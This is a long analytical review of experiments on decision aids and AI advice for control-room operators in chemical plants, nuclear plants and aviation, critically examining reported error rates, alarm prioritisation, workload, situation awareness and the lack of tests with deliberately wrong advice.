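- In scenario 3, a temperature controller fails in the part of the plant that recovers heat, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and must keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes are up. This fault causes an alarm flood, meaning more alarms in a short time than an operator can assess.

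*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, based on 87 of the participants. In the first two scenarios, a person succeeded if the tank pressure was normal or rising at the end and the plant had not shut down. In the third, a person failed if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. The paper's error rate is therefore the share of people who failed the whole task. Someone who opened the wrong procedure, noticed and recovered counts as a success, despite making a human error in the sense used so far.

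### Faster reactions and similar failure rates

AI advice had its largest effect on speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the advice. They measured reaction time from the start of the fault until the operator switched the relevant control to manual. With advice, the average fell from 276 seconds to 107 in scenario 1 and from 267 to 63 in scenario 2. Both differences were highly significant. In scenario 3 it fell from 190 to 117, which could have been chance. Operators reacted faster partly because the software could announce a fault before any alarm sounded.

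The failure rates did not show the same pattern. The table gives the *p*-value for each added aid, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the aid had no effect.

| Aid added | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm colours (group 2 against 1) | 1 | 0.806 | 0.034 |
| On-screen procedures (3 against 2) | 1 | 0.339 | 0.555 |
| AI advice (4 against 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.176 |

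In scenario 1, the chance of success was 98% or 99% in every group, according to a statistical model that Amazu and colleagues fitted to the results. People without advice took over four minutes to react and nearly all of them still saved the tank, so reacting in under two minutes could prevent very few failures. The aid had its clearest effect on reaction time, but across all the scenarios, reaction time did not help predict failure in either of the two models the researchers tried.

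The difference was not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of the advice. In scenario 3, the fitted model gives a failure rate of about 64% without advice. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, two groups of 21 would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 64% to about 25%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In scenario 2, the model gives failure rates of 14% without advice and 9% with it. Detecting a difference of that size would take over 600 people per group.

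The modelled figures are only a rough guide. In scenario 3, the model gives success rates of 36% without advice and 31% with it. In groups of 21, that is a difference of about one person, which would produce a *p*-value close to 1, but the test on the actual results gave 0.176. The second model, a logistic regression, reverses the order and makes the fourth group, which had AI advice, the most successful. But it treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups, so it is weak evidence that the fourth group did best.

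Other measures favour the advice more clearly. Amazu and colleagues graded outcomes in the tank scenarios from safe, through air entering the tank, to shutdown and implosion. In scenario 2, outcomes were better with AI advice (*p* = 0.004), even though the failure rate was no different. Keeping air out of a methanol tank improves safety, but a count of failures may not show this. People with the advice also had fewer alarms in scenarios 1 and 2, probably because they acted before the problem spread.

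The papers' measure of "overall performance" deserves less weight because, in the first two scenarios, it is another measure of speed. It ranks people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm, with the fastest quarter rated "optimal" and the slower half "poor". People with AI advice did significantly better on this measure in those scenarios, but a person rated "poor" may still have handled the fault well.

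In the tank scenarios, "response time" is the time taken to make a particular correction, so shorter is better. But in scenario 3, according to *Managing the unexpected*, it is how long the operator kept the temperature under control, out of a possible 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report averages of 788 seconds without AI advice and 680 with it, and count the shorter time as better. If they used the same measure, the operators with advice lost control sooner on average. The difference was not significant, but it does not support the claim that the advice helped in the hardest scenario.

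### Alarm prioritisation in an alarm flood

Alarm prioritisation means ranking or filtering alarms so that the critical ones stand out. The CISC researchers used red for high-priority alarms, orange for medium and yellow for low. In scenarios 1 and 2, which set off few alarms, the colours made no difference to the failure rate. In scenario 3, which set off a flood of alarms, the modelled chance of success rose from 22% with white alarms to 52% with coloured ones.

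Control-room observations suggest why. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that people with white alarms chose which one to deal with by trial and error. Some followed the procedure for a less important alarm, failed to solve the problem and had to start again. The logs from scenario 3 fit this account, since people with coloured alarms kept the temperature under control for longer (*p* = 0.002). Their "higher response times" are an advantage under the definition in *Managing the unexpected*, although the paper mentions them as if they were a drawback.

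The colours did not reduce the number of alarms in the flood (*p* = 0.584), and the group with colours also silenced and acknowledged more alarms than the group without. Some of the CISC papers describe the aid as filtering out minor alarms, but the display the volunteers used only coloured them. The result therefore supports ranking alarms while leaving them all visible, and it does not show that hiding the minor ones would be safe.

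There are two reasons for caution. First, with nine tests of failure rates, the chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 by luck is about 37% if the tests are independent. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would require a *p*-value below 0.006, so 0.034 is too high. Second, groups 3 and 4 had the same coloured alarms, yet their modelled chances of success in scenario 3 were only 36% and 31%. Either something about the on-screen procedures cancelled much of the benefit, or group 2 happened to contain more capable people. Amazu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that paper may suit complex situations better, but their comparison of paper with on-screen procedures (*p* = 0.555) does not support that.

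Colours also have limits in reducing overload. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, but none did, with or without colours.

### Disputed effects on workload and awareness

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* states in its abstract that the decision aid can reduce cognitive workload, but its workload scores do not show this. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between people with and without AI advice (*p* = 0.59 on one test and 0.21 on another). Of the six components, only frustration was lower with the advice, while mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly. The paper also cites a lower heart rate among people with the advice, but that comparison involved 31 people and was borderline (*p* = 0.05 and 0.09). The evidence supports the narrower claim that the advice made the task less frustrating.

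The papers report conflicting results on situation awareness, sometimes within the same paper. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people with AI advice scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which researchers question them during the task, but no differently on SART, in which they rate themselves. They suggest that people had come to depend on the software and understood the plant less well. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same two groups and reported increased situation awareness in their abstract. However, their results section reports lower scores on both SART and SPAM, and their discussion concludes that awareness was lower. The later journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), still claims an increase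 in its abstract, although its introduction warns of a possible decrease.

The AI group's lower SPAM scores are also weak evidence that the advice reduced awareness, because the groups answered different questions. People without AI advice had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, and then why the critical alarm had gone off. People with it had to say what the decision aid was about, what it had suggested, and whether it was clear what they should do. The researchers usually asked their questions around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), they questioned the AI group straight after particular actions, in some cases as early as the 2nd minute, when people had had less time to take in the situation. Researchers then scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5, and could tell from the questions which group a person was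 in. The advice may have reduced people's awareness of the plant, but this comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of different questions.

In questionnaires completed after each scenario, people who rated their own situation awareness highly had failed less often, and those who reported a high workload had failed more often. These results do not show that raising awareness scores would prevent failures, because the outcome may have affected the ratings. Someone who has just watched a reactor overheat is likely to report that the task was demanding and hard to understand.

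### Slips, skipped steps and conflicting instructions

*Lessons Learnt* describes what people did wrong, using Reason's categories of slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. It does not report how often each type occurred.

Some errors were slips or misreadings rather than mistakes in diagnosis. One participant meant to close a window showing part of the plant but pressed the emergency shutdown. Both buttons were blue. The researchers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button after a similar incident. A clearer difference in colour would probably have prevented the slip. Other participants misread the name of an alarm and opened the procedure for a different one.

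The decision aid also created new opportunities for error. Several people did not notice at first that it had made a suggestion. Many forgot to press the button that acknowledged the advice, a step that existed only because of the aid. More seriously, some people accepted correct advice but left out crucial steps in carrying it out, and so failed to solve the problem. An evaluation that recorded only whether operators accepted recommendations would miss these failures.

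Some people abandoned correct instructions because the plant responded slowly. They could not tell whether their actions were working, decided they were not, and tried something else. Instructions to monitor the plant "for a while" made this worse because they did not specify how long to wait.

People in the AI group saw the software's short list and the full written procedure on the same screen. The two were compatible, but the short list left out some steps and adapted others to the situation. People who tried to follow both sometimes got confused and thought the instructions conflicted, and they then tended to stop using the AI advice. Many others relied on the written procedures from the start, and some turned to the software only when they were running out of time. This would ordinarily count as under-reliance, because the advice they ignored was generally sound. But a plant's written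 procedures carry official authority, so an operator who sees an apparent conflict has good reason to prefer them. Installing a decision aid therefore also means comparing its advice, line by line, with the documents operators already use.

### The missing test of wrong advice

None of the CISC papers describes a condition in which the software was designed to give wrong advice. The closest cases were scenarios 2 and 3, where its first recommendation did not solve the problem. In scenario 2, the software first diagnoses a fault in the valve's controller. After ten seconds it reassesses, finds that the flow still does not match, and correctly identifies the main nitrogen supply as the cause. In scenario 3, it first recommends setting the cooling water by hand, which cannot work because the manual control has also failed, and then advises the operator to call the supervisor. Because the software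 corrected itself in both cases, waiting for the next message would protect an operator from errors of this kind, but not from a wrong diagnosis that the software kept repeating.

The published simulator dataset includes the recommendations that appeared and whether the participant adopted them, so an analyst could check what happened to people who acted on the first, unsuccessful advice in scenario 3. The papers do not report this analysis.

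Abbas and colleagues instead treated the agent's suggested values as ideal and measured each person's "error" as the distance from them. Larger distances went with slower recovery, as one would expect if the advice was good. But this measure is valid only if the agent's suggestions were right, so it can't be used to test whether following them reduces errors. An operator who rightly departed from a bad suggestion would be scored as making an error. The claim that people relied too heavily on the software has a similar problem. Eye-tracking showed that people with AI advice looked more at the suggestions than at the written procedures, which is evidence of reliance, but it is over-reliance only if the advice was wrong or needed checking.

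The gap matters for anyone deciding whether to install such a system, because the previous section's threshold for how often advice must be right to do more good than harm depends on how many people fail with wrong advice. Suppose, generously, that the modelled figures for scenario 2 are exact, so that 14% of people fail without advice and 9% with right advice. If 60% would fail with wrong advice, the advice would have to be right more than 46/51 of the time, or about 90%. If only 30% would fail, the threshold would be about 76%. Both the 60% and the 30% are invented, because nobody measured the failure rate with wrong advice. Without that rate, the experiment cannot show whether the aid would reduce errors in a plant where it is sometimes wrong.

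The experiment also did not test the software working alone. The researchers could have let the software carry out its own recommendations in a simulator and recorded how often the tank or reactor survived. If it had saved the reactor every time in scenario 3, the AI group's failures there would have come from people ignoring the advice or carrying it out badly. Frequent failures by the software would have meant that the advice itself was the problem, which would need a different remedy.

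### Predicting when an operator will fail

The CISC researchers also explored an aid that monitors the operator as well as the plant. Control systems already log which alarms operators acknowledge, which displays they open and when they move a valve. If software can predict from these logs that an operator is about to fail, it could warn them or call for help, and nobody would need to wear an eye tracker.

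The better of the two models in *Managing the unexpected* correctly classified 89.5% of the results as successes or failures. The test sets contained an average of 82 results, of which 59 were successes, so a program that always predicted success would be right 72% of the time. The model identified about 18 of the 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure three or four times. But its strongest predictor was the total number of alarms during the scenario, which operators in a control room would know only after the event was over. A high total is also partly a result of the failure it is supposed to predict.

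Abbas and colleagues used a model that processes the logs as they arrive. They report that it predicted failure in scenario 3 with 95.8% accuracy, well in advance, but they do not describe testing it on people whose data was not used to build it. They propose that such software could offer to take over a control task, with the operator's approval, when it predicts that the operator will fail. No experiment has yet shown that such a warning or offer reduces failures in this plant. A false alarm could also do harm by interrupting an operator who is coping.

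### From students to working operators

All of these results come from one simulator and from people who had about an hour to learn it. The CISC researchers state in several papers that their volunteers lacked the experience of control-room operators and that real operators should take part next. It is hard to say how that experience would change the results. Experienced operators would probably diagnose more faults unaided, which leaves less for an aid to improve. They might also be better at spotting wrong advice, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest for people who are good at a task. But years of correct advice might make them less inclined to check it, an effect that a two-hour session cannot reproduce.

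Other experiments in the process industries add little evidence on this question. In their review of earlier work, Amazu and colleagues mention only a few experiments on alarm system design, including a 2022 simulation study by Simonson and colleagues. Several studies tracked people's eye movements while they controlled a simulated plant, but each task was a single step shown on the screen, whereas a real operator would have to find and follow a procedure. Earlier designs for diagnostic software based on similar probability networks, including a 2005 design for industrial plants, were published without user tests. A 2023 experiment by Balaji and colleagues compared software with people handling a plant disturbance, but it had only 11 participants, and the software simulated an operator's thinking and did not advise anyone.

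Real plants could supply some of the missing evidence from their logs. *Managing the unexpected* notes that plants store records of manual interventions but rarely analyse them. The researchers had tried to do so with data from a gas company, but the way it kept its records made it hard to reconstruct what operators had done. To measure errors with a decision aid, a plant would need to log each recommendation, whether the operator followed it, and what the fault turned out to be. The CISC simulator recorded the recommendations and the operators' responses automatically, and its designers knew what the faults were because they had caused them. In a working plant, someone has to investigate each event to find out whether the advice was right.

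## What have studies of nuclear control rooms found?

In two experiments on simulated nuclear control rooms, students made fewer errors with a decision aid than without one. Only one of the experiments has published error counts, and they are so low that chance could explain much of the improvement. Evidence from working plants is mostly about screens and mouse-operated controls, which have introduced new errors.

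### Finding the right procedure

Nuclear operators handle most faults by following written procedures, which means that much of the diagnosis is deciding which procedure to open. The Korean APR1400 reactor has about a hundred abnormal operating procedures, which cover faults that have not yet become emergencies. Each lists its entry conditions, meaning the alarms and readings that justify using it.

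Several faults can set off the same alarm. If the water level drops in a tank that supplies the reactor's cooling system, the cause may be a leak, a valve stuck shut or a faulty level sensor, and each may need a different procedure. A crew that follows the wrong procedure can spend several minutes on steps that don't address the fault. Meanwhile, the plant may get closer to a trip, an automatic shutdown of the reactor, after which the crew has to work through emergency procedures as well.

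An aid that detects a fault early gives the crew more time to choose a response. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* gives the example of a small cooling-system leak, which may not be obvious until a reading crosses a critical threshold.

### How the aids work and how they can mislead

A computerised procedure shows the operator the text of the current step, live plant readings for the values it refers to, and a box to tick. More automated versions check whether a condition holds and point to the next step, and some let the operator control equipment from the same page. If a sensor has failed, the software may check the condition against a false reading and direct the operator to the wrong step. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2014) point out another drawback in *Study on Human Errors in DCS of a Nuclear Power Plant*. A paper procedure makes it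 easy to see which steps are done and which are coming, while on a screen the operator has to navigate to find out.

AI event diagnosis goes a stage further and suggests which procedure to open. Engineers train a model on simulated faults, and it then compares alarms and readings from the plant with the patterns it has learned. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display for such a model. It can show the operator:

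- the most likely event, with the number of its procedure
- other candidates, each with a confidence level
- the readings that contributed most to the diagnosis
- whether the plant meets the procedure's entry conditions
- whether any sensor seems faulty
- how long the plant has before it trips

Cho and Lee give three reasons why these models can be wrong. A model may behave unpredictably when it meets a fault unlike those in its training data, a broken instrument can distort its input, and a real plant does not behave exactly like the simulator that produced the data. The entry conditions and sensor checks can help the operator catch such mistakes. But the display puts the top diagnosis in a yellow panel, which the operator has to select to see the other candidates. An operator in a hurry could therefore see only one answer, although the designers wanted to avoid presenting a single confirmed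 diagnosis. The paper describes the design but does not test it on operators.

The third kind of aid uses a large language model to explain a diagnosis made by other software. Engineers at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory built one around a diagnostic program called PRO-AID. According to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID compares live readings with the values a model predicts for a healthy plant, then uses the mismatches to list possible faults and their probabilities. A second program structures the reasoning and limits what the language model can write. The language model then explains the fault in ordinary language and answers operators' questions. For instance, if a flow meter read low while the pump speed and downstream pressure matched a normal flow, the language model might explain that the meter is probably faulty and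 name the readings that contradict it.

The engineers added the second program to stop the language model from inventing facts. At best, this makes the explanation faithful to PRO-AID's diagnosis, which could still be wrong. A fluent account of a wrong diagnosis could be more persuasive than a bare list of probabilities. The engineers tried the system at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem. According to Enlit, they believe this shows the system can be trusted in complex systems, but one fault is too little evidence for that.

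Andreas Bye of the Halden project, a Norway-based international research programme on nuclear control rooms, is more cautious. Bye (2026) notes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. That standard fits equipment that controls the plant directly, but advice could be wrong far more often and still help. Bye also asks whether operators will trust a language model when it fails and distrust it when it is right. The paper sets out questions for research and reports no experiment.

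### Two experiments with students

Hsieh (2011), in *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, tested a simpler aid that needed no machine learning. Hsieh compiled a database of the symptoms of each abnormal event by studying the procedures and by observing and interviewing operators. The software matched current symptoms against the database and suggested the likely procedures. Graduate students acted as operators, and Hsieh compared the diagnoses they made using the aid with diagnoses made using operators' existing method.

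With the aid, decisions took about 25% less time and accuracy rose by about 18%. The students also overlooked significantly less and reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Hsieh and colleagues published the work in a 2012 journal article.

The 18% is a change in accuracy, which can correspond to very different changes in the error rate. If accuracy rose by 18 percentage points from 80%, the error rate fell by nine-tenths, from 20% to 2%. If accuracy rose by 18% of a starting value of 60%, the error rate fell by about a quarter, from 40% to about 29%.

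*Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems* (Lee and Seong, 2007) reported error counts for each of four aids. The participants were 17 graduate students at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, each with more than three years of nuclear engineering experience. On a small simulator, they had to identify pipe and tube breaks using only changes in the plant's readings. For some of these accidents, they then carried out a simplified emergency procedure of 28 steps.

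The first aid listed each alarm with its time and plotted the trend of the related reading. The second listed possible faults, gave each a certainty score that it updated every second, and listed the symptoms to expect. The third was a computerised procedure. The fourth, called operation validation, displayed a warning when a student tried an action that was not in the procedure. The student could then execute the action or cancel it.

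The table gives the average number of errors per student. The last column shows approximate totals, calculated by multiplying these averages by 17. This assumes that all 17 students worked both with and without each aid. They probably did, because nearly every average matches a whole number of errors divided by 17.

| Error | Aid | Average without | Average with | Implied totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
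| Wrong diagnosis, in 8 events | Alarm information | 0.88 | 0.59 | 15 and 10 |
| Wrong diagnosis, in 8 events | Fault diagnosis | 0.88 | 0.65 | 15 and 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, in 8 events | Both of these | 0.88 | 0.47 | 15 and 8 |
| Omitted step, in 16 steps | Computerised procedure | 0.30 | 0.12 | 5 and 2 |
| Wrong next step, in 16 steps | Computerised procedure | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4 and 2 |
| Wrong action, in 9 actions | Operation validation | 0.29 | 0.06 | 5 and 1 |

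Errors fell with the aid in every comparison, and the largest proportional fall came with the simplest aid, a warning before an unlisted action. However, the totals are small. The students made 136 diagnoses in each condition, and their error rate fell from about 11% to 6% with both diagnostic aids. If the diagnoses were independent, a gap of that size would occur by chance alone about one time in eight. Practice could also explain part of the gap if the students worked without aids first, but the paper does not give the order.

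The software that named faults also did no better than the list of alarms and trends (11 errors against 10), though a difference of one error is too small to show which is better. Presenting the raw data better might achieve much of what a diagnostic program does. Similarly, coloured alarms gave the clearest benefit in the formaldehyde-plant experiment.

Lee and Seong put the overall probability of failure at roughly 21% without the aids and 8% with all four, but they do not show how they calculated these figures. They also concluded that aids help more in complex situations, based on a comparison of workload in two accidents. Workload fell by about 7 points when a steam generator tube ruptured and by about 4 in a simpler loss of coolant. They acknowledge that their simulator had only twenty indicators and that the scenarios were fairly straightforward. Their journal article, *Experimental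 Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance* (Lee and Seong, 2009), again reports fewer errors and a lower workload, with the clearest effect in complex situations.

The 2007 paper describes no trial in which the fault diagnosis was wrong, so it leaves the same gap as the formaldehyde-plant experiment.

### Tests with professional crews

Professional operators know the procedures far better than students do, and they work in crews whose members can catch each other's mistakes. Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has built control-room simulators for studying such crews. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, by Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, describes a prototype from the laboratory that combines digital alarms, computerised procedures, plant diagrams and a module that recommends actions. In *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a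 computerized operator support system HMI*, the laboratory's researchers put a version of the prototype into a full-scale simulator with both analog and digital controls. This version was designed to help operators run the system that regulates the volume and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water.

In August 2017, Idaho National Laboratory had a three-person crew compare the existing analog turbine controls, a digital version with two displays, and that digital version with an added overview screen. The study examined how the controls presented information and did not test AI advice. A session with one crew can help designers find a confusing label or a missing reading, but it is far too small to estimate how often crews make errors.

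Researchers have also studied how much of an emergency procedure software should carry out. Qing, Liu and colleagues examined how digitising these procedures affects operators' mental workload and situation awareness in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*. Neither measure is a count of errors.

To estimate error rates, analysts need data on many people doing the same tasks. Licensed operators are scarce, so the NRC ran three large experiments to develop a way of using novices. It later added formerly licensed operators and other nuclear experts. Analysts can use the former operators' results to check whether the novices' results apply to experienced people.

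### More tests of software than of people

Four of the studies above tested people using a nuclear decision aid or computerised procedure: the Hsieh study, the Lee and Seong study, the study by Qing and colleagues, and the Idaho crew evaluation. The error figures quoted here come from the Hsieh study and the Lee and Seong study, which both tested students.

Two other studies, the Argonne trial and one by Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024), tested the software. Reddy, Gursel and colleagues used data from a physical test bed to build models that identify human errors, estimate the certainty of each result and show which readings drove it. They suggest that such models could explain errors to operators, but they measured only the models' accuracy and certainty.

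This count covers only examples, so it understates the imbalance. Cho and Lee describe a large body of work on machine learning for nuclear faults, most of which reports high accuracy on a predefined list of events. That accuracy is an estimate of how often the advice would be right if real faults resembled the test set, but not of how often operators would make errors when using it.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph*, tested software that translates each step of a procedure into mouse clicks and then makes the clicks itself. Six graduate students worked through five tasks on a reactor simulator, with a reward for the fastest. The researchers report that automation greatly reduced completion times. That may be useful, but the software carries out the steps rather than advising an operator. The reward for speed also probably encouraged the students to make errors, as the researchers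 intended.

### Errors that come with screens

In an older control room, every dial and switch has a fixed place on a panel. In a digital one, most of the information is shown on a few screens, and the operator has to find the right page before reading a value or moving a valve. Having to find the page creates opportunities for error unrelated to diagnosis.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digitized Nuclear Power Plants*, studied these errors in the control room of LingAo II, China's first digital plant to use procedures organised by the physical state of the reactor. The Chinese researchers spent about 50 hours observing in the plant and 600 hours in its simulator, where they watched 20 crews. They learned little about human behaviour from ordinary event reports, and more from over 400 short reports in which operators described their own small errors,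 such as pressing the wrong button, typing the wrong number or opening the wrong screen.

Zou and colleagues sorted the possible errors into 39 types, of which 18 involved managing the interface. They also found slips in actions that used to be almost automatic. Pressing a physical button takes little thought, but finding and clicking its equivalent on a crowded screen requires attention. Wrong actions made up 59% of all errors and omitted actions 21%, whereas the older reliability method THERP treats omissions as the main type. If these proportions are typical, error probabilities derived from analog control rooms may be misleading for digital ones.

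Dai and colleagues give more detail on reports from a digital plant, probably the same one, since the two papers share several authors. Over 18 months, operators reported 29 errors in carrying out actions. In 15 of these they acted on the wrong target, usually by opening the wrong display. They or someone else corrected 13 of the 29 immediately, but five affected plant systems, and in one a safety valve moved six times. Operators also reported 18 failures of monitoring, such as not watching a water level while filling a tank. They noticed none of these themselves; an alarm, a colleague or another check revealed the problem.

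This difference suggests that self-reports undercount omissions. Operators usually notice right away when they open the wrong page, but they may never find out that they failed to look at a gauge. The 59% and 21% therefore cover only the errors operators noticed and wrote down, and the true share of omissions is probably higher.

Operators may also notice less of each other's work than they used to. Zou and colleagues found that each operator at LingAo II works at a separate workstation, where others cannot easily see their actions. A decision aid would do little about this, because even if it recommends the right procedure, the operator can still click on the wrong pump.

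Screens and procedures can also conflict. A procedure might tell the operator to confirm that a valve is "available" when the screen shows only "open" or "closed". In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in reports of events at Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface deficiencies in 42.6% of events, and the odds that someone had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the others.

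Xiao and colleagues say they analysed 59 events, but no whole number of events out of 59 comes to the reported 42.6%. With so few events, an odds ratio of 2.35 could also easily arise by chance. They also confuse odds with probability when they state that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a deviation. If half of the events without interface problems involved a deviation, odds 2.35 times as high would mean that about 70% of the events with interface problems did, an increase of two-fifths.

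### The fall from 49% to 41%

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a language-model assistant for nuclear control rooms, states in its introduction that studies report a fall in human-error incidents from 49% to 41% with the move to digital interfaces. These figures seem to show that digital control rooms have reduced human error overall, but the paper cites no study for them and names no country, group of plants or period. *AutoGraph*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, attributes about 48% of reportable events in US plants to human error, citing records of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. That is close to 49%, but it is a single figure with no comparison before and after digitisation.

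Even if the two percentages are correct, they are shares of incidents, and a share can fall without any reduction in errors. Suppose a group of plants had 100 incidents a year, 49 of them involving human error. If new electronics then caused 20 more equipment failures a year and operators made as many errors as before, human error would account for 49 of 120 incidents, or 41%. The share would also fall to 41% if incidents with human error rose from 49 to 71 while those without it doubled from 51 to 102. Better human performance alone would produce the same fall only if it cut incidents with human error from 49 to about 35.

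A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per year of operation, and analysts would have to classify reports from both periods in the same way. *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, applied one classification scheme to 190 event reports. Researchers would also have to allow for other changes, because a plant that replaces its control room usually retrains its operators and rewrites its procedures.

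The figure would still not be evidence about AI advice, because *NuHF-Claw* links the fall to digital interfaces, and a control room can be fully digital without software that diagnoses faults or recommends actions. The paper warns in the same passage that digital controls introduce new kinds of error. Zou and colleagues report that human-factor events at LingAo II had "relatively increased", though they give no rate. They attribute the increase to operators' reduced ability to supervise one another.

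Han and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants*, expect AI to bring a similar trade-off. As the technology matures, they write, operators may make fewer direct errors at the controls but suffer more from reduced situation awareness and from automation bias, which means relying on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Their paper reviews regulatory guidance, so this is a forecast. An experiment that gives operators deliberately wrong advice could test it.

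## How do decision aids affect pilots and air traffic controllers?

Aviation researchers have tested operators with deliberately poor advice since at least the early 1990s. In their simulators, good advice usually helped pilots choose better or faster, while wrong advice sometimes made them do worse than pilots with no aid. Most of the groups had only eight to ten people, so the experiments are better evidence of how advice misleads pilots than of how often it does.

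### Planning a route around storms

Airline crews often change their route in flight to avoid thunderstorms. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a program that helps crews plan these changes. Thirty airline pilots, ten for each version, worked through the same four flights. Every pilot had a weather map on one screen and figures for fuel and arrival time on another.

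In the simplest version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, timing and best altitudes. The second version could also propose a route on request, once the pilot had set limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also displayed a suggested route at the start, before the pilot asked.

The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, a weakness the researchers knew about. If the forecast showed that a gap between two storms would stay open, the computer would send the aircraft through it.

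The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, showed this weakness. The automatic suggestion led east between two severe thunderstorm cells, in a region where summer storms can grow quickly. A western route was more sensible. One of the ten pilots without suggestions chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. This is the expected order, but with groups this small, a gap between one and four would arise by chance about three times in ten.

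Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it. They then returned to the computer's route without considering whether the storms beside it might grow. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliant" too shallow a label for this behaviour because it does not explain how the display affected the pilots' thinking. The suggestion seems to have become the default, which these pilots kept once they had found a fault in the alternative.

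Results from the first flight support the idea that the planning method matters. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which ran close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten who drew their own route stayed further away. They had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft would turn and saw how little room the forecast left. Both routes were acceptable, so neither choice was an error. The researchers had not predicted the difference in routes.

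Good advice helped on the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet. Winds favoured going north of the storm, and the computer suggested that route. Four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south, compared with one pilot who could ask for advice and none who received it automatically. Three of the pilots without suggestions never looked at the winds. Going south used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer.

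The automatic suggestion appears to have prevented four poor choices on the second flight and added three on the third. The choices it prevented would have wasted some fuel, while those it added would have taken passengers between two severe storms. This is a real example of the weighting problem described earlier, in which an aid reduces the number of errors but increases the harm.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a later run of the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Using results from both groups, Smith and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* that a suggestion shown early, while a person is still working out what the problem is, affects how that person assesses the situation as well as which plan they choose. A poor suggestion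 can push them strongly towards a poor decision. Designers often keep a person in charge to handle cases the software cannot, but an early suggestion weakens this safeguard in those cases.

### Displays of the aircraft's state and of what to do

Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Either can stall, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. The remedies conflict, because a pilot normally responds to a wing stall by pushing the nose down and adding power, whereas a tailplane stall requires pulling back on the controls. Pilots mostly detect ice by looking for it, and they often can't see the tailplane from the cockpit.

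Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two displays that help pilots respond to ice on the aircraft. A status display showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while a command display recommended a response. Of the four stages of automation, the status display supports analysis and the command display supports choosing what to do.

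The researchers divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine, one for each display and one with no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers recorded how often the aircraft stalled, and a stall is much closer to an accident than a slow reaction or a high workload score.

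The difference probably arises because a status display leaves the pilot to decide what to do, whereas a command such as "pull back" can be followed at once. While deciding how to respond to a report of ice on the wing, the pilot might notice that the control column is shaking but the rest of the aircraft is not. Pilots therefore have a higher error rate when a command display is wrong than when a status display is wrong (*e*₂ in the earlier formula). If pilots do equally well with either display when it is right, the command display has to be right more often to be worth having.

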